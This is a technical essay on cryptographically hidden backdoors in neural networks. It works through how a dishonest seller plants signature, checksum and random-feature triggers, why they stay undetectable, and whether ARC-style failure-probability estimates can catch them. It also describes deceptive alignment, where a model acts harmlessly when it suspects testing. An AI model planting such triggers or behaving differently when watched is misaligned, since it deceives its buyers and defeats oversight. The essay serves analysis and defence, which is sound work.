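# How often a network with a cryptographically hidden trigger fails on natural inputs

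## The hidden trigger and the probability being estimated

A backdoor in a neural network is a deliberately planted, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular property, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network does what its buyer expects. In much of the early research, one group planted backdoors, often by corrupting the training data, another published a detector, and a third found a way past it. In 2022 four computer scientists used cryptography to build triggers that nobody can find without a secret key, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Other researchers have since asked how to estimate a network's failure rate when failures are too rare to turn up in any test. The two lines of work seem to conflict, because it seems impossible to estimate how often a trigger causes failures if nobody can find the trigger.

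### The bank and the seller

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and either approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on held-out data, which are applications of the kind it expects to receive and has not shown to Snoogle. If the classifier is as accurate as Snoogle promised, the bank starts using it.

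The test is a sound measure of average accuracy, but it misses a mechanism that Snoogle has built into the classifier. Snoogle can get any application approved by changing a few bits of the file, such as the low-order digits of the requested amount. An applicant who wanted 25,000 dollars might ask for 25,013 instead. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people whom the bank would otherwise turn down. None of the held-out applications has the right digits, and the bank could try random changes to the digits for years without success.

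### Signature schemes

Snoogle's tool is the digital signature, which software companies use every day to prove that an update really comes from them. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- Key generation takes a length n, the security parameter, and produces a secret signing key and a public verification key.
- Signing takes the secret key and a message, and produces a signature, which is a string of bits.
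- Verification takes the public key, a message and a supposed signature, and accepts or rejects.

Cryptographers define unforgeability, the security guarantee of a signature scheme, with a game. An attacker receives the public key and may request signatures on as many messages of her choice as she has time for. She wins if she then produces a valid signature on a message for which she had not requested one. In the strong version, which Goldwasser and colleagues use, she also wins by producing a new signature on a message she had already requested a signature for. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially in n, wins with only negligible probability.

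A quantity is "negligible" if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once the key length n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. The term describes how fast a quantity shrinks as keys get longer, so it gives an actual number only once someone chooses a key length. Schemes of this strength exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though nearly all of modern cryptography assumes they do.

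Digital signatures are useful for a backdoor because anyone with the public key can recognise a validly signed message, but only someone with the secret key can make one.

### The signature-triggered network

Snoogle starts from an honest classifier h and reads each input as three consecutive pieces: a long piece w, a single bit y, and a last piece σ that is as long as a signature. The backdoored classifier treats the pair (w, y) as a message and σ as a candidate signature on it. Its rule is short:

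- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), output +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1;
- otherwise, output whatever h outputs on the whole input.

To trigger it, the key-holder takes any application, sets y to the answer she wants, signs the result and writes the signature into the last piece. If the signature has n bits, she changes at most n + 1 bits of the input and leaves w unchanged.

In a neural network, Snoogle implements the rule with extra neurons. Any circuit of logic gates has an equivalent network of simple threshold units with the same depth, so Snoogle can run the verification procedure in parallel with the original classifier and add a final selector that outputs one of the two results. Goldwasser and colleagues show that verification needs only four layers with lattice-based signature schemes, and that a network with four or more layers gets no deeper.

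The loan form is too small for the construction, which needs inputs longer than n + 1 bits, with that many bits to spare. A signature of a few hundred bits will not fit into the last digits of one loan amount, but it will fit into a photograph or a long document.

Because the check is a signature, someone who can read the network still cannot use the backdoor on new inputs without the signing key. A simpler backdoor in the same paper uses a checksum, a fixed parity condition on groups of input bits. Anyone who reads that network can work out the condition and use the backdoor. The signature version contains only the public key, which does not help with signing. Intercepting triggered inputs does not help either. A bank that catches ten triggered applications can feed those ten back into the classifier, but it cannot produce an eleventh. This property is called non-replicability.

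### What "undetectable" means

The formal definition compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor and also returns a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish networks produced by the two procedures with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the test can access. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box undetectability is stronger because it also covers tests that receive the complete network, including every weight and connection.

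The signature construction is black-box undetectable. The backdoored network and the original agree exactly on every input without a valid signature, and an efficient tester cannot produce a valid signature, so her queries return the same answers from both networks. This does not guarantee white-box undetectability. The paper says "we make no effort to hide the signature scheme", and an engineer who inspected the network's internals might well notice a block of neurons that verifies signatures, which a loan classifier has no obvious reason to do.

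Someone who noticed the backdoor would still be unable to trigger it. Even with all the weights, no efficient procedure without the secret key can find an input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. Detecting the backdoor may therefore be possible even though finding an input that triggers it is infeasible. Discussions of "undetectable" backdoors can easily confuse these two tasks, and much of the later analysis depends on the distinction.

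Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box undetectable backdoor is a separate construction for a narrower class of models, those trained with random Fourier features. In this technique, the first layer of a network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the layer after it. The seller runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which she draws from a distribution that looks like the prescribed one to anyone who cannot solve certain lattice problems. However, the backdoor is easy to copy. The key-holder triggers it by adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after this change can subtract one from the other to recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

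### The failure probability

So far the bank has worried about whether a backdoor exists. It can also ask how often the classifier will go wrong. The notation here follows *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical approaches to AI alignment. The paper's running example is a powerful engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. M is the model, x is an input and M(x) is the output.

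The catastrophe detector C is a procedure that looks at an output and returns 1 if it counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. ARC has drastic failures in mind, behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as a plan for a doomsday device; a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian falls short of the threshold. The definition works for any yes-or-no property, though. For the bank, C would return 1 when the classifier approves a loan that it ought to have refused. (To judge that, C has to see the application as well as the verdict, which ARC allows but leaves out of the notation.)

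The other ingredient is a distribution D, a stated way of generating inputs. The failure probability is then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D.

A network's failure probability is defined only relative to an input distribution D. The same bank classifier has one failure probability when D is applications from ordinary customers and another when D is applications from customers who have paid Snoogle.

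Nobody yet knows how to build a reliable C for catastrophic actions. ARC's default proposal is to have a weaker but trusted model inspect the action. The inspecting model would have more time to think than M had, could query M about each part of the action, and would flag anything it did not understand. A much more capable M might still get a harmful action past the inspector, and the inspector might raise false alarms more often than real failures occur. These are serious problems for the programme as a whole, but they have little bearing on signature triggers, where the puzzle remains even if C is perfect.

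### Why counting failures does not work

The obvious way to measure a failure probability p is to draw N inputs from D, run the model on each and count the failures. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. With a million samples and p equal to 10⁻¹⁰, a tester has about one chance in ten thousand of seeing a failure. With p equal to 10⁻²⁰, she has about one chance in a hundred trillion. She will almost certainly count zero in both cases, so she can't tell the two models apart. From zero failures in N samples, she can conclude only that p is below about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence.

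Wu and Hilton (2024) formally stated the remaining problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. In low-probability estimation, one is given a model, a formally specified input distribution and a yes-or-no property of the output. The task is to estimate the probability that the output has the property, even when that probability is far too small for the property to show up in a feasible number of samples.

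The difference between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ matters because a model in use receives many more inputs than any test contains. At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ means one failure about every ten days, and 10⁻²⁰ means one in roughly 270 million years. Wu and Hilton also point to distribution shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was tested on. An event that is almost impossible on the test inputs may be fairly common on the later ones.

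ARC's main reason for estimating such probabilities is deceptive alignment, its term for a system with harmful aims that pretends to be harmless while it believes it is in training. The standard remedy for rare misbehaviour is adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that make the model fail and developers train the failures away. This does nothing about inputs the team never finds, and a deceptive model would try to behave well on any input that looks like a red team's. ARC argues that such a model will sometimes misjudge whether it is being tested. These slips might be far too rare for a red team to see, yet far more frequent than catastrophes from a harmless model, which would have to arrive at a complicated harmful plan by accident. A rough estimate would be enough to tell the two apart, since it would only need to show that the model deliberately does harm under some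 conditions.

### Estimates from the inside of a model

Estimating such probabilities without seeing a failure requires looking at how the model computes. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose that studying C shows that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and studying M and D shows that the conditions are statistically independent. If each condition holds once in a million inputs, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by counting failures would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total, none of which needs to be a failure.

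This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. ARC therefore insists that an estimator must account for the model's real structure, including any correlations introduced by training or a malicious designer.

Knowing a function's structure can even let us estimate the probability of an output when no one can find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton make this point with SHA-256, a standard hash function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. A random input has about a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing a particular 256-bit string, but no one has a feasible way to find an input that does.

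The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its general goal the matching sampling principle. In its simplest form, this is a conjecture that, for every kind of network, an estimator that reasons from the network's structure can match the accuracy of random sampling in the same computing time, if it has a suitable explanation of that structure. When failures are rare enough, an estimator can meet this accuracy condition by always answering zero. If the failure probability is p, sampling with N draws has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N, while answering zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below about 1/N. ARC is betting, however, that a method that matches sampling on all networks by deduction will, on trained networks, do far better than sampling, because trained networks have a great deal of structure to exploit.

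The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, describes the goal of this work. Developers would monitor training and record structure as it enters the weights. They would use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, without having to wait for even one catastrophic sample, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

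### The apparent conflict

A signature trigger looks like the worst possible case for this plan, because undetectability means that no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from an honest one. An efficient estimator that gave noticeably higher failure probabilities for backdoored networks would be such a test, since the bank could run it on Snoogle's classifier and compare the result with an honest classifier's, so no such estimator can exist. If the estimator works only from queries, the black-box guarantee is enough to rule it out.

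That argument does not apply to an estimator that reads the weights, because the signature construction does not hide its verification circuit. This advantage may be temporary, since a seller could try to disguise the circuit. The Alignment Research Center researcher concedes that standard analysis would be hopeless in the worst case against weights that an adversary has obfuscated (rewritten so that they reveal nothing beyond input-output behaviour). He proposes watching the network during training, before the disguise is complete, but the bank could not do this because it bought a finished product.

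The bank also cannot rely on the mistakes that were expected to expose a deceptive model. A model that guesses whether it is being tested will sometimes guess wrong, whereas a verification algorithm accepts valid signatures and rejects everything else. The forum post *Where did D go* attributes the power of such triggers to an information asymmetry, since the attacker can later send a signal that the defender never knew to test for.

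It seems to follow that an estimator must miss the backdoor. It will return the same near-zero estimate for an honest classifier and for Snoogle's. Whether that estimate is wrong for Snoogle's depends on how often the trigger fires on inputs from D.

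## Why the trigger almost never fires by chance

The trigger in Snoogle's network fires only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A process that produced such inputs without the secret key, even by accident, would be a way to forge signatures, so the security of the signature scheme limits how often the trigger can fire on ordinary inputs.

### From a lucky sampler to a forger

A distribution is samplable if an efficient algorithm can draw inputs from it. Inputs are natural if they come from an efficient process that has neither the secret key nor anything signed with it. Loan applications from ordinary customers, random strings, and a red team's best attempts to break the network all count as natural.

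Let S be a process of this kind, and let e be the probability that an input from S contains a valid signature. A forger can use S in three steps:

1. She receives the public key, as every attacker in the unforgeability game does.
2. She runs S once and splits the resulting input into w, y and σ, just as the network would.
3. She submits (w, y) as her message and σ as its signature.

The forger wins exactly when the input would have fired the trigger, so she wins with probability e. She never requested a signature, so any valid message-signature pair counts as a forgery. She is efficient because S is, so unforgeability implies that e is negligible.

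This remains true if S studies the network. Building the backdoored network requires only the honest classifier h and the public key, so the forger can build it herself and give it to S. S may then read every weight or search for inputs that activate the verification circuit, and e is still negligible. Goldwasser and colleagues can therefore make their claim about every efficient procedure, not just random testing.

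e is an average over the keys the seller might have generated. Some keys could have a higher rate, but few can have a much higher one. If the average is 2⁻¹²⁸, at most one key in 2⁶⁴ can have a rate above 2⁻⁶⁴, because a larger share of such keys would raise the average above 2⁻¹²⁸.

The step from the trigger to the failure probability is short. Write h* for the backdoored network. On any input without a valid signature, h and h* give the same output, so the catastrophe detector C gives the same verdict on both. The two failure probabilities can differ only through inputs that fire the trigger:

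|Pr[C(h*(x)) = 1] − Pr[C(h(x)) = 1]| ≤ e.

The backdoored network's failure probability therefore differs from the clean network's by only a negligible amount. If a clean loan classifier wrongly approves 2 per cent of natural applications, Snoogle's version also wrongly approves about 2 per cent, and an estimate of almost zero would be wrong for both.

*Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) describes a defence that also relies on a random string almost never being a valid signature. Before passing each input to the classifier, the bank can overwrite the part that would hold the signature with a random string. The trigger then almost never fires, even if the key-holder wrote the original input. The bank has to know which part to overwrite, and it loses any useful information that was there.

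Because the trigger doesn't fire on natural inputs, the backdoor is also protected from further training. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output. The verification circuit always rejects natural inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues observe that if its last unit is a threshold or a similar switch, the derivatives inside the circuit vanish. A bank that kept training the network on its own customers' data would then leave the backdoor intact.

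### The same result for any undetectable backdoor

The forging argument relies on the details of the signature construction. A more general argument uses only the definition of undetectability, so it also covers backdoors that work quite differently.

Suppose that D is samplable and C is efficient. A tester receives a network produced by either the honest training procedure or the backdoored one. She draws one input from D, runs the network on it, and applies C to the output to check for a failure. The probability that she reports a failure is the average failure probability of the networks that the procedure produces, so the gap between the two procedures' averages equals her advantage at telling them apart. She is efficient, so if the backdoor is undetectable, this gap is negligible. Black-box undetectability is enough because she only queries the network.

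Testing one input reveals little when the gap is small, but testing many gives a reliable result. If honest networks failed on 1 per cent of inputs and backdoored ones on 2 per cent, a tester could run 10,000 inputs and call the network backdoored if she counted more than 150 failures. She would be wrong less than once in a thousand trials. In general, detecting a gap of 1/q takes on the order of q² inputs. If q grows only polynomially with the key length, so does q², and the test would expose the backdoor efficiently.

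Repeated testing also shows that there can't be a few networks that fail often while the average failure rate stays low. If one in a thousand of Snoogle's networks failed noticeably more often than honest networks do, a tester who counted failures would flag Snoogle's networks at a higher rate than honest ones, by about one in a thousand. That difference is not negligible, so the backdoor would not be undetectable.

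Goldwasser and colleagues argue that if honest training produces accurate classifiers, an undetectable backdoored procedure must produce them too, because a tester can measure accuracy. Backdoored inputs must therefore have "vanishing density" in the data.

An undetectability proof compares the backdoored network with clean ones, so its implications depend on which networks count as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues use the networks that a stated training algorithm produces. This doesn't work for a pretrained model from elsewhere, because nobody knows what other weights the same process might have produced. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a 2026 paper on hiding sparse secrets in a model's weights, instead takes one benign model, adds a small amount of random noise to its weights, and uses the resulting family of models as the clean reference. This kind of proof ties the backdoored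 model's failure rate to that of the benign model and its near copies, so the backdoored model will fail often if the benign one does.

Both arguments limit the difference between two probabilities but not their ratio. Suppose a clean network fails once in 10⁴⁰ inputs and a trigger fires once in 10³⁰. The backdoored network then fails ten billion times as often as the clean one, though neither is likely to fail in practice. An estimate of "almost zero" is accurate for both by ordinary standards, but an estimator would need extraordinary precision to show that one of the networks has an extra cause of failure.

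### When the result holds

**The theorem assumes that the process producing the inputs doesn't have the signing key.** Someone with the key can sign every input she makes, and the trigger fires on all of them. The failure probability may also be close to 1 on the uniform distribution over validly signed inputs. Anyone can define this distribution, and someone with unlimited time could sample from it by trying every possible σ until one passes, but no efficient process can do so without the key. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the network is safe on every distribution that can be defined. A trigger that depends on the answer to some other hard puzzle would need separate treatment, because the process producing the inputs might solve that puzzle.

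**The data contain no signed inputs.** Unforgeability doesn't prevent a signature that already exists from being copied. Suppose ten of Snoogle's clients have already used the profile-cleaning service, and their applications are among the million in the bank's archive. If the bank tests the classifier on random draws from the archive, the trigger fires on average once in 100,000 draws. If all ten approvals were wrong, the failure probability on this distribution is at least 10⁻⁵, which is large enough for ordinary sampling to detect.

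A copy of an old triggered input works only if it is exact, because the signature covers w and y, and under strong unforgeability even a changed σ will almost certainly fail. A triggered photograph that loses a few bits to compression no longer fires the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using error-correcting codes to make the backdoor less fragile, but then slightly damaged copies would also work. The seller should also use a fresh key. If Snoogle reused the key that signs its software updates, every published update would make a genuine signature public.

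The requirement that the detector C be efficient hardly matters for the signature-triggered network if C looks only at the input and the output. Both networks produce the same output whenever the signature is invalid, so C's running time makes no difference on those inputs. The requirement does matter if C also sends its own queries to the model, as ARC's proposed inspector would. C could then in principle submit a signed input itself, so it has to be subject to the same limits as the sampler.

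The general argument requires C to be efficient. For example, an honest model might add truly random digits to each answer, while a backdoored one adds digits from a cryptographic generator. No efficient test can distinguish the generated digits from random ones, so none can tell the models apart. But if C had unlimited time, it could recognise nearly all the generated digits and label them failures. The failure probability would then be close to 0 for the honest model and close to 1 for the backdoored one.

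### Seeing triggered inputs does not help

If triggered inputs helped people make new ones, a single leak might raise the failure probability without limit. The signature construction avoids this because it is non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues define this property formally by comparing two attackers.

Two kinds of attacker receive the backdoored network, but only the first may also ask the key-holder to convert inputs of her choice into triggered ones. Each tries to find two inputs that are close together but get different outputs, and the first may not reuse a triggered input she was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, some efficient attacker of the second kind does equally well, up to a negligible difference.

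The definition compares attackers because ordinary classifiers already have weaknesses. Researchers can often find a small change to an image that makes a classifier with no backdoor mislabel it. Most real networks would not meet a definition that required attackers to find no weaknesses.

To prove that the signature construction meets the definition, Goldwasser and colleagues show how the second attacker can imitate the first. She generates her own pair of keys, replaces the seller's public key in the network with hers, and runs the first attacker's procedure. Whenever the procedure needs a triggered input, she signs one herself. The new triggered input it returns cannot contain a valid signature she did not supply, because that would be a forgery. So the weakness it found must be an ordinary weakness of h, which the original network shares.

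A leak of k triggered inputs therefore adds at most those k to the triggered inputs that can turn up in the world. The failure rate can be high on a distribution that repeats them, but it stays negligible on new inputs.

### Putting numbers on "negligible"

To get a numerical bound, suppose each natural input has at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, of containing a valid signature. The chance that at least one of N inputs contains one is then at most N × 2⁻¹²⁸. At a billion queries a day, it would take about 2.7 million years to reach 10¹⁸ inputs, and the bound would still be only about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

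Cryptographers often give a weaker guarantee, in which the attacker's chance of success grows with the amount of computation she performs. At 128-bit security, an attacker who performs T steps succeeds with probability at most about T/2¹²⁸. Generating inputs also takes computation, and in the worst case all of it helps to produce a signature. If each input takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, the bound per input rises to 2⁻⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Over 10¹⁸ inputs, the chance that the trigger ever fires is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 300 million.

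| Security level | Form of the guarantee | Bound per input | Bound over 10¹⁸ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | Fixed chance per input | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 128 bits | Work divided by 2¹²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 64 bits | Fixed chance per input | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.05 |
| 64 bits | Work divided by 2⁶⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | No useful bound |

The work-based figures are upper bounds and probably far too high, since the steps that go into producing a holiday photograph or a loan application do nothing to forge a signature. They are still safer to quote, because they assume nothing about where inputs come from except how much work it takes to make them. The 64-bit rows show how much the figures depend on the security level. At that level, an attacker with serious computing power could forge signatures, so describing the risk as "negligible" would not reassure the bank.

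### The checksum trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler backdoor that makes its trigger rare with a checksum instead of a signature. The seller divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret random bit for each. The bit sets whether the group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates. If every group matches its bit, the trigger fires and the network outputs the sign of one chosen coordinate.

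For any fixed input, each group matches with probability one half over the choice of secret bits, so all n match with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This calculation needs no cryptographic assumption and holds even if a process with unlimited computing power chose the inputs, as long as it did so without knowing the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n = 2048 as an example, which gives a rate far below any in the table.

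The figure is an average over secret strings. If all natural inputs shared the same odd-even pattern, one secret string in 2ⁿ would make the trigger fire on every natural input, and the others would make it fire on none. The seller would be extremely unlikely to pick that one string.

On inputs generated independently of the network, the checksum network therefore fails as often as the clean one, just as the signature-triggered network does. But anyone who reads the weights can trigger the checksum backdoor on any input by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. Triggered examples also reveal the secret, and one is enough for someone who knows the groups, because its odd-even pattern is the secret string. So for the checksum network, unlike the signature-triggered one, "natural" must exclude inputs from anyone who has studied the network or seen it triggered.

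Triggers that a network learns from corrupted training data have a similar weakness. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that if training reliably installs a trigger rule from a feasible number of labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. The guarantee for signatures therefore does not apply to learned triggers, some of which are rare in testing but common in use.

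### The random-feature backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box undetectable backdoor has no separate check that could fire or stay silent. In the classifier's first layer, each random feature of an input x has the form

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers, b is a random offset, and ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies g and x entry by entry and adds up the results. Training finds a weight for each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum is the classifier's answer.

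An honest trainer draws the entries of g independently from a normal distribution. A malicious trainer first picks a secret shift s, then draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. When the key-holder adds s to an input, the angle inside every cosine moves by a whole number of full turns plus a half turn. A half turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so every feature and their weighted sum change sign, and the answer flips. The proof requires the sum to stay far enough from zero that small inaccuracies can't prevent the flip.

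Every input z is the shifted version of another input, z − s, so the network has no special class of triggered inputs whose frequency could be measured. "Failure on natural inputs" can only mean the classifier's ordinary error rate. The forging argument doesn't apply here, but the general argument does. If certain lattice problems are hard, the backdoored classifier's average error rate on any samplable distribution is within a negligible amount of an honest classifier's.

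When the key-holder adds a shift s to an input x, the classifier reverses its answer. If the shift is too small to change the right answer, exactly one of the classifier's two answers is wrong. A key-holder who shifts a random half of her inputs therefore gets an error rate of 50 per cent, however accurate the classifier is on ordinary data.

The natural failure rate can be far from zero. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a small implementation in which the backdoored classifier scored 68.8 per cent on clean data and an honest one scored 68.4 per cent. Both failed on nearly a third of natural inputs, and the backdoor made no visible difference. The real key flipped 86.9 per cent of answers, while a random false key flipped 48.9 per cent, which is what chance would produce.

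That second figure points to a weakness, since an outsider without the key could change about half of the answers by adding a random shift. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the random-feature backdoor at producing adversarial examples, a more general problem that they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out. So the backdoor is well hidden, but the key gives its owner little advantage over attackers who lack it.

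### Backdoors that make different inputs look alike

The trainer can also make the secret shift s preserve the network's answers. In Vaikuntanathan and colleagues' version, the trainer draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a whole number. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine through full turns, so the output stays the same even if s is large. The key-holder can therefore produce two very different inputs that the network treats as identical. A face-recognition system with this flaw might match a stranger's photograph to an employee's.

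Bogdanov and colleagues build such backdoors into deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n. The later layers can learn freely, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, like the pixel values of a digital image.

The seller picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then draws each row of A at random subject to the condition that its product with z is almost zero. This makes A(x + z) almost equal to Ax, so the later layers produce nearly equal outputs for x and x + z. Without that condition, a typical entry of Az would be around 100 in size when n = 10,000 and m = 100. The seller can get every entry down to around 10⁻²⁸, while the best known efficient method for finding such a z after A is drawn gets them down to around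 10.

Here, a pair of different inputs fails if the distance between their outputs is below a stated threshold, so C has to take both outputs as input. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that if learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, is hard, then no efficient algorithm without z can find such a pair with more than negligible probability, even if it has all the weights. The forging argument then applies almost unchanged. A natural process that produced failing pairs with probability e would be an algorithm that finds them with probability e, so e must be negligible.

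Honest networks of this type also contain failing pairs, because they compress so many possible inputs so heavily that some pairs must map to nearly the same point. Nobody can find the pairs in an honest network. The seller's only advantage is that she built her network so that she would know some of its pairs.

The word "statistically" in the paper's title refers to how well the backdoor is hidden. The weights of honest and backdoored networks have nearly identical probability distributions, with a distance between them of about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. No test can tell the two apart with an advantage larger than this distance, even with unlimited computing time. The average failure rates of the two kinds of network also differ by at most this distance, for any input distribution chosen without knowledge of z and any detector, however slow.

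That covers more distributions and detectors than the general argument did, but the bound is much looser. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, which is far too large to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. A better proof can't make the bound negligible, because Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test that achieves an advantage of order √(m/n). The test adds up the squares of all the entries of A. In this example the total is normally about a million and varies by about 1,400 from one honest network to the next, while the backdoor lowers it by about 100 on average. That difference is almost useless for judging a single network, though someone who collected a couple of thousand from the same seller could probably notice it. The near-zero rate of failing pairs on natural inputs therefore depends on how hard the pairs are to find, because undetectability alone would not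 establish it.

Like the random-feature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because the difference between an input and its partner is z. Bogdanov and colleagues propose a benign use in which the trainer reveals z to prove that she made the network, and anyone can check her claim with two queries. Anyone who has seen the proof can then produce failing pairs at will, so the bound no longer applies to their inputs.

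## The view that the estimate is right and the danger lies with the key-holder

Snoogle's backdoored network and an honest one fail equally often on natural inputs, up to a negligible difference. On one view, it is therefore no mistake to estimate almost the same failure rate for both, and the backdoor is dangerous only because some people have the signing key.

### What an impossibility result needs

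To prove that no efficient method can estimate failure probabilities, a critic needs two networks that no efficient method can tell apart but that fail at different rates. Any single estimate is then wrong for at least one of them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes two kinds of function. One returns 0 on every input, and the other returns 1 on a single input out of N and 0 on the rest. ARC expects that, for a suitable family of logical formulas, telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard. The true probability of returning 1 on a random input is 0 for the first kind and 1/N for the second, so an estimator that gives both the same number must be wrong about at least one. If both kinds are equally common, 1/(2N) is a reasonable estimate, though it is off by 1/(2N) every time.

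The critic can also cite the signature backdoor, which produces two networks that look alike to anyone who can only query them. But their failure probabilities differ by at most the chance of an accidental trigger, so one estimate can be right for both.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define a backdoored function as one that an attacker substitutes for the original and that disagrees with it on at most a small share of the input distribution. If that share is one in a billion, the two functions' failure probabilities differ by at most one in a billion, whatever counts as a failure. The paper examines whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives, because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that recognising a backdoored network can be infeasible.

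The signature backdoor does rule out other things a buyer might want, including a certificate of robustness. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and a robust classifier has none. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an ideal training algorithm that always produces robust classifiers. An undetectable backdoor for that algorithm produces a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. An efficient test that certifies the honest classifier will therefore almost always certify the backdoored one too.

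A robustness certificate covers every input, so a single signed application makes it false. Such applications almost never occur, so they barely affect the failure probability, which is an average.

| Question | Honest network | Signature-triggered network | Can one answer be right for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a backdoor? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it free of adversarial examples? | Yes, with ideal training | No | No |
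| How often does it fail on natural inputs? | p | p, to within a negligible amount | Yes |

### Splitting the yearly risk

A correct estimate for natural inputs leaves out whatever the key-holder does. The total risk over a year has two parts:

yearly risk ≤ N × p + q.

N is the number of natural inputs the model receives in a year, and p is the probability that any one of them causes a failure. q is the probability that a key-holder gets at least one triggering input to the model during the year. The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes every triggering input causes a failure and ignores overlap between its two parts.

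Suppose the model is ARC's engineering assistant and a failure is a catastrophe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues write in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current language models receive billions of queries a day. At one billion a day over a year, N is about 3.65 × 10¹¹. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the first part is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is below 10⁻⁸. Almost all of that comes from the clean model's failures, since accidental triggers add at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ per input at 128-bit security.

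If q is one in a thousand, the key-holder accounts for all but about four millionths of the total risk. Halving q would halve that risk, while making the model a thousand times safer on natural inputs would have no noticeable effect on it.

q depends on three things, and little can be learned about any of them from the weights. To use invented figures, there might be a 5 per cent chance that the seller planted a backdoor and that someone still has the key. If so, there might be a 10 per cent chance that this person wants to cause a catastrophe during the year, and then a 20 per cent chance that she can get a signed input to the model intact. Multiplying these gives one in a thousand.

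- **Access.** The network contains only the public key. If an employee copies the secret key or sells it to a stranger, q rises, but every weight stays the same.
- **Motive.** A backdoor in a loan classifier is worth more after the bank raises its lending limit. The bank can make that change without touching the network.
- **Input channels.** Suppose two banks buy identical copies of a classifier that reads scanned documents. One accepts the applicant's file exactly as uploaded. The other prints each document and scans it again, which changes enough bits to break almost any signature.

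The two banks have the same weights but different values of q, so no method that uses only the weights can estimate q correctly for both. This holds even without cryptography.

The weights matter for q in one respect, because q would fall to zero if the bank could establish that its network had no backdoor. Undetectability means that a bank that can only query the network cannot establish this, and white-box undetectability means that no bank can, even one that can inspect the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. On this view, their conclusion is right and is about q.

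The bank can still look for evidence about how the seller made the network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the seller could supply a cryptographic proof that she ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. The proof alone would not stop the random-feature backdoor, which tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank would also have to supply those numbers or make sure they were properly random. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the network. The method also assumes that the bank can specify the algorithm, which is unlikely if it hired Snoogle for its expertise.

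The key-holder accounts for most of the failures in this calculation only because the clean model almost never fails. A loan classifier that wrongly approves 2 per cent of a million applications a year makes 20,000 mistakes. If ten of Snoogle's clients use the backdoor, they add ten more. The bank may care more about those ten because they are fraud, but they hardly change its error rate.

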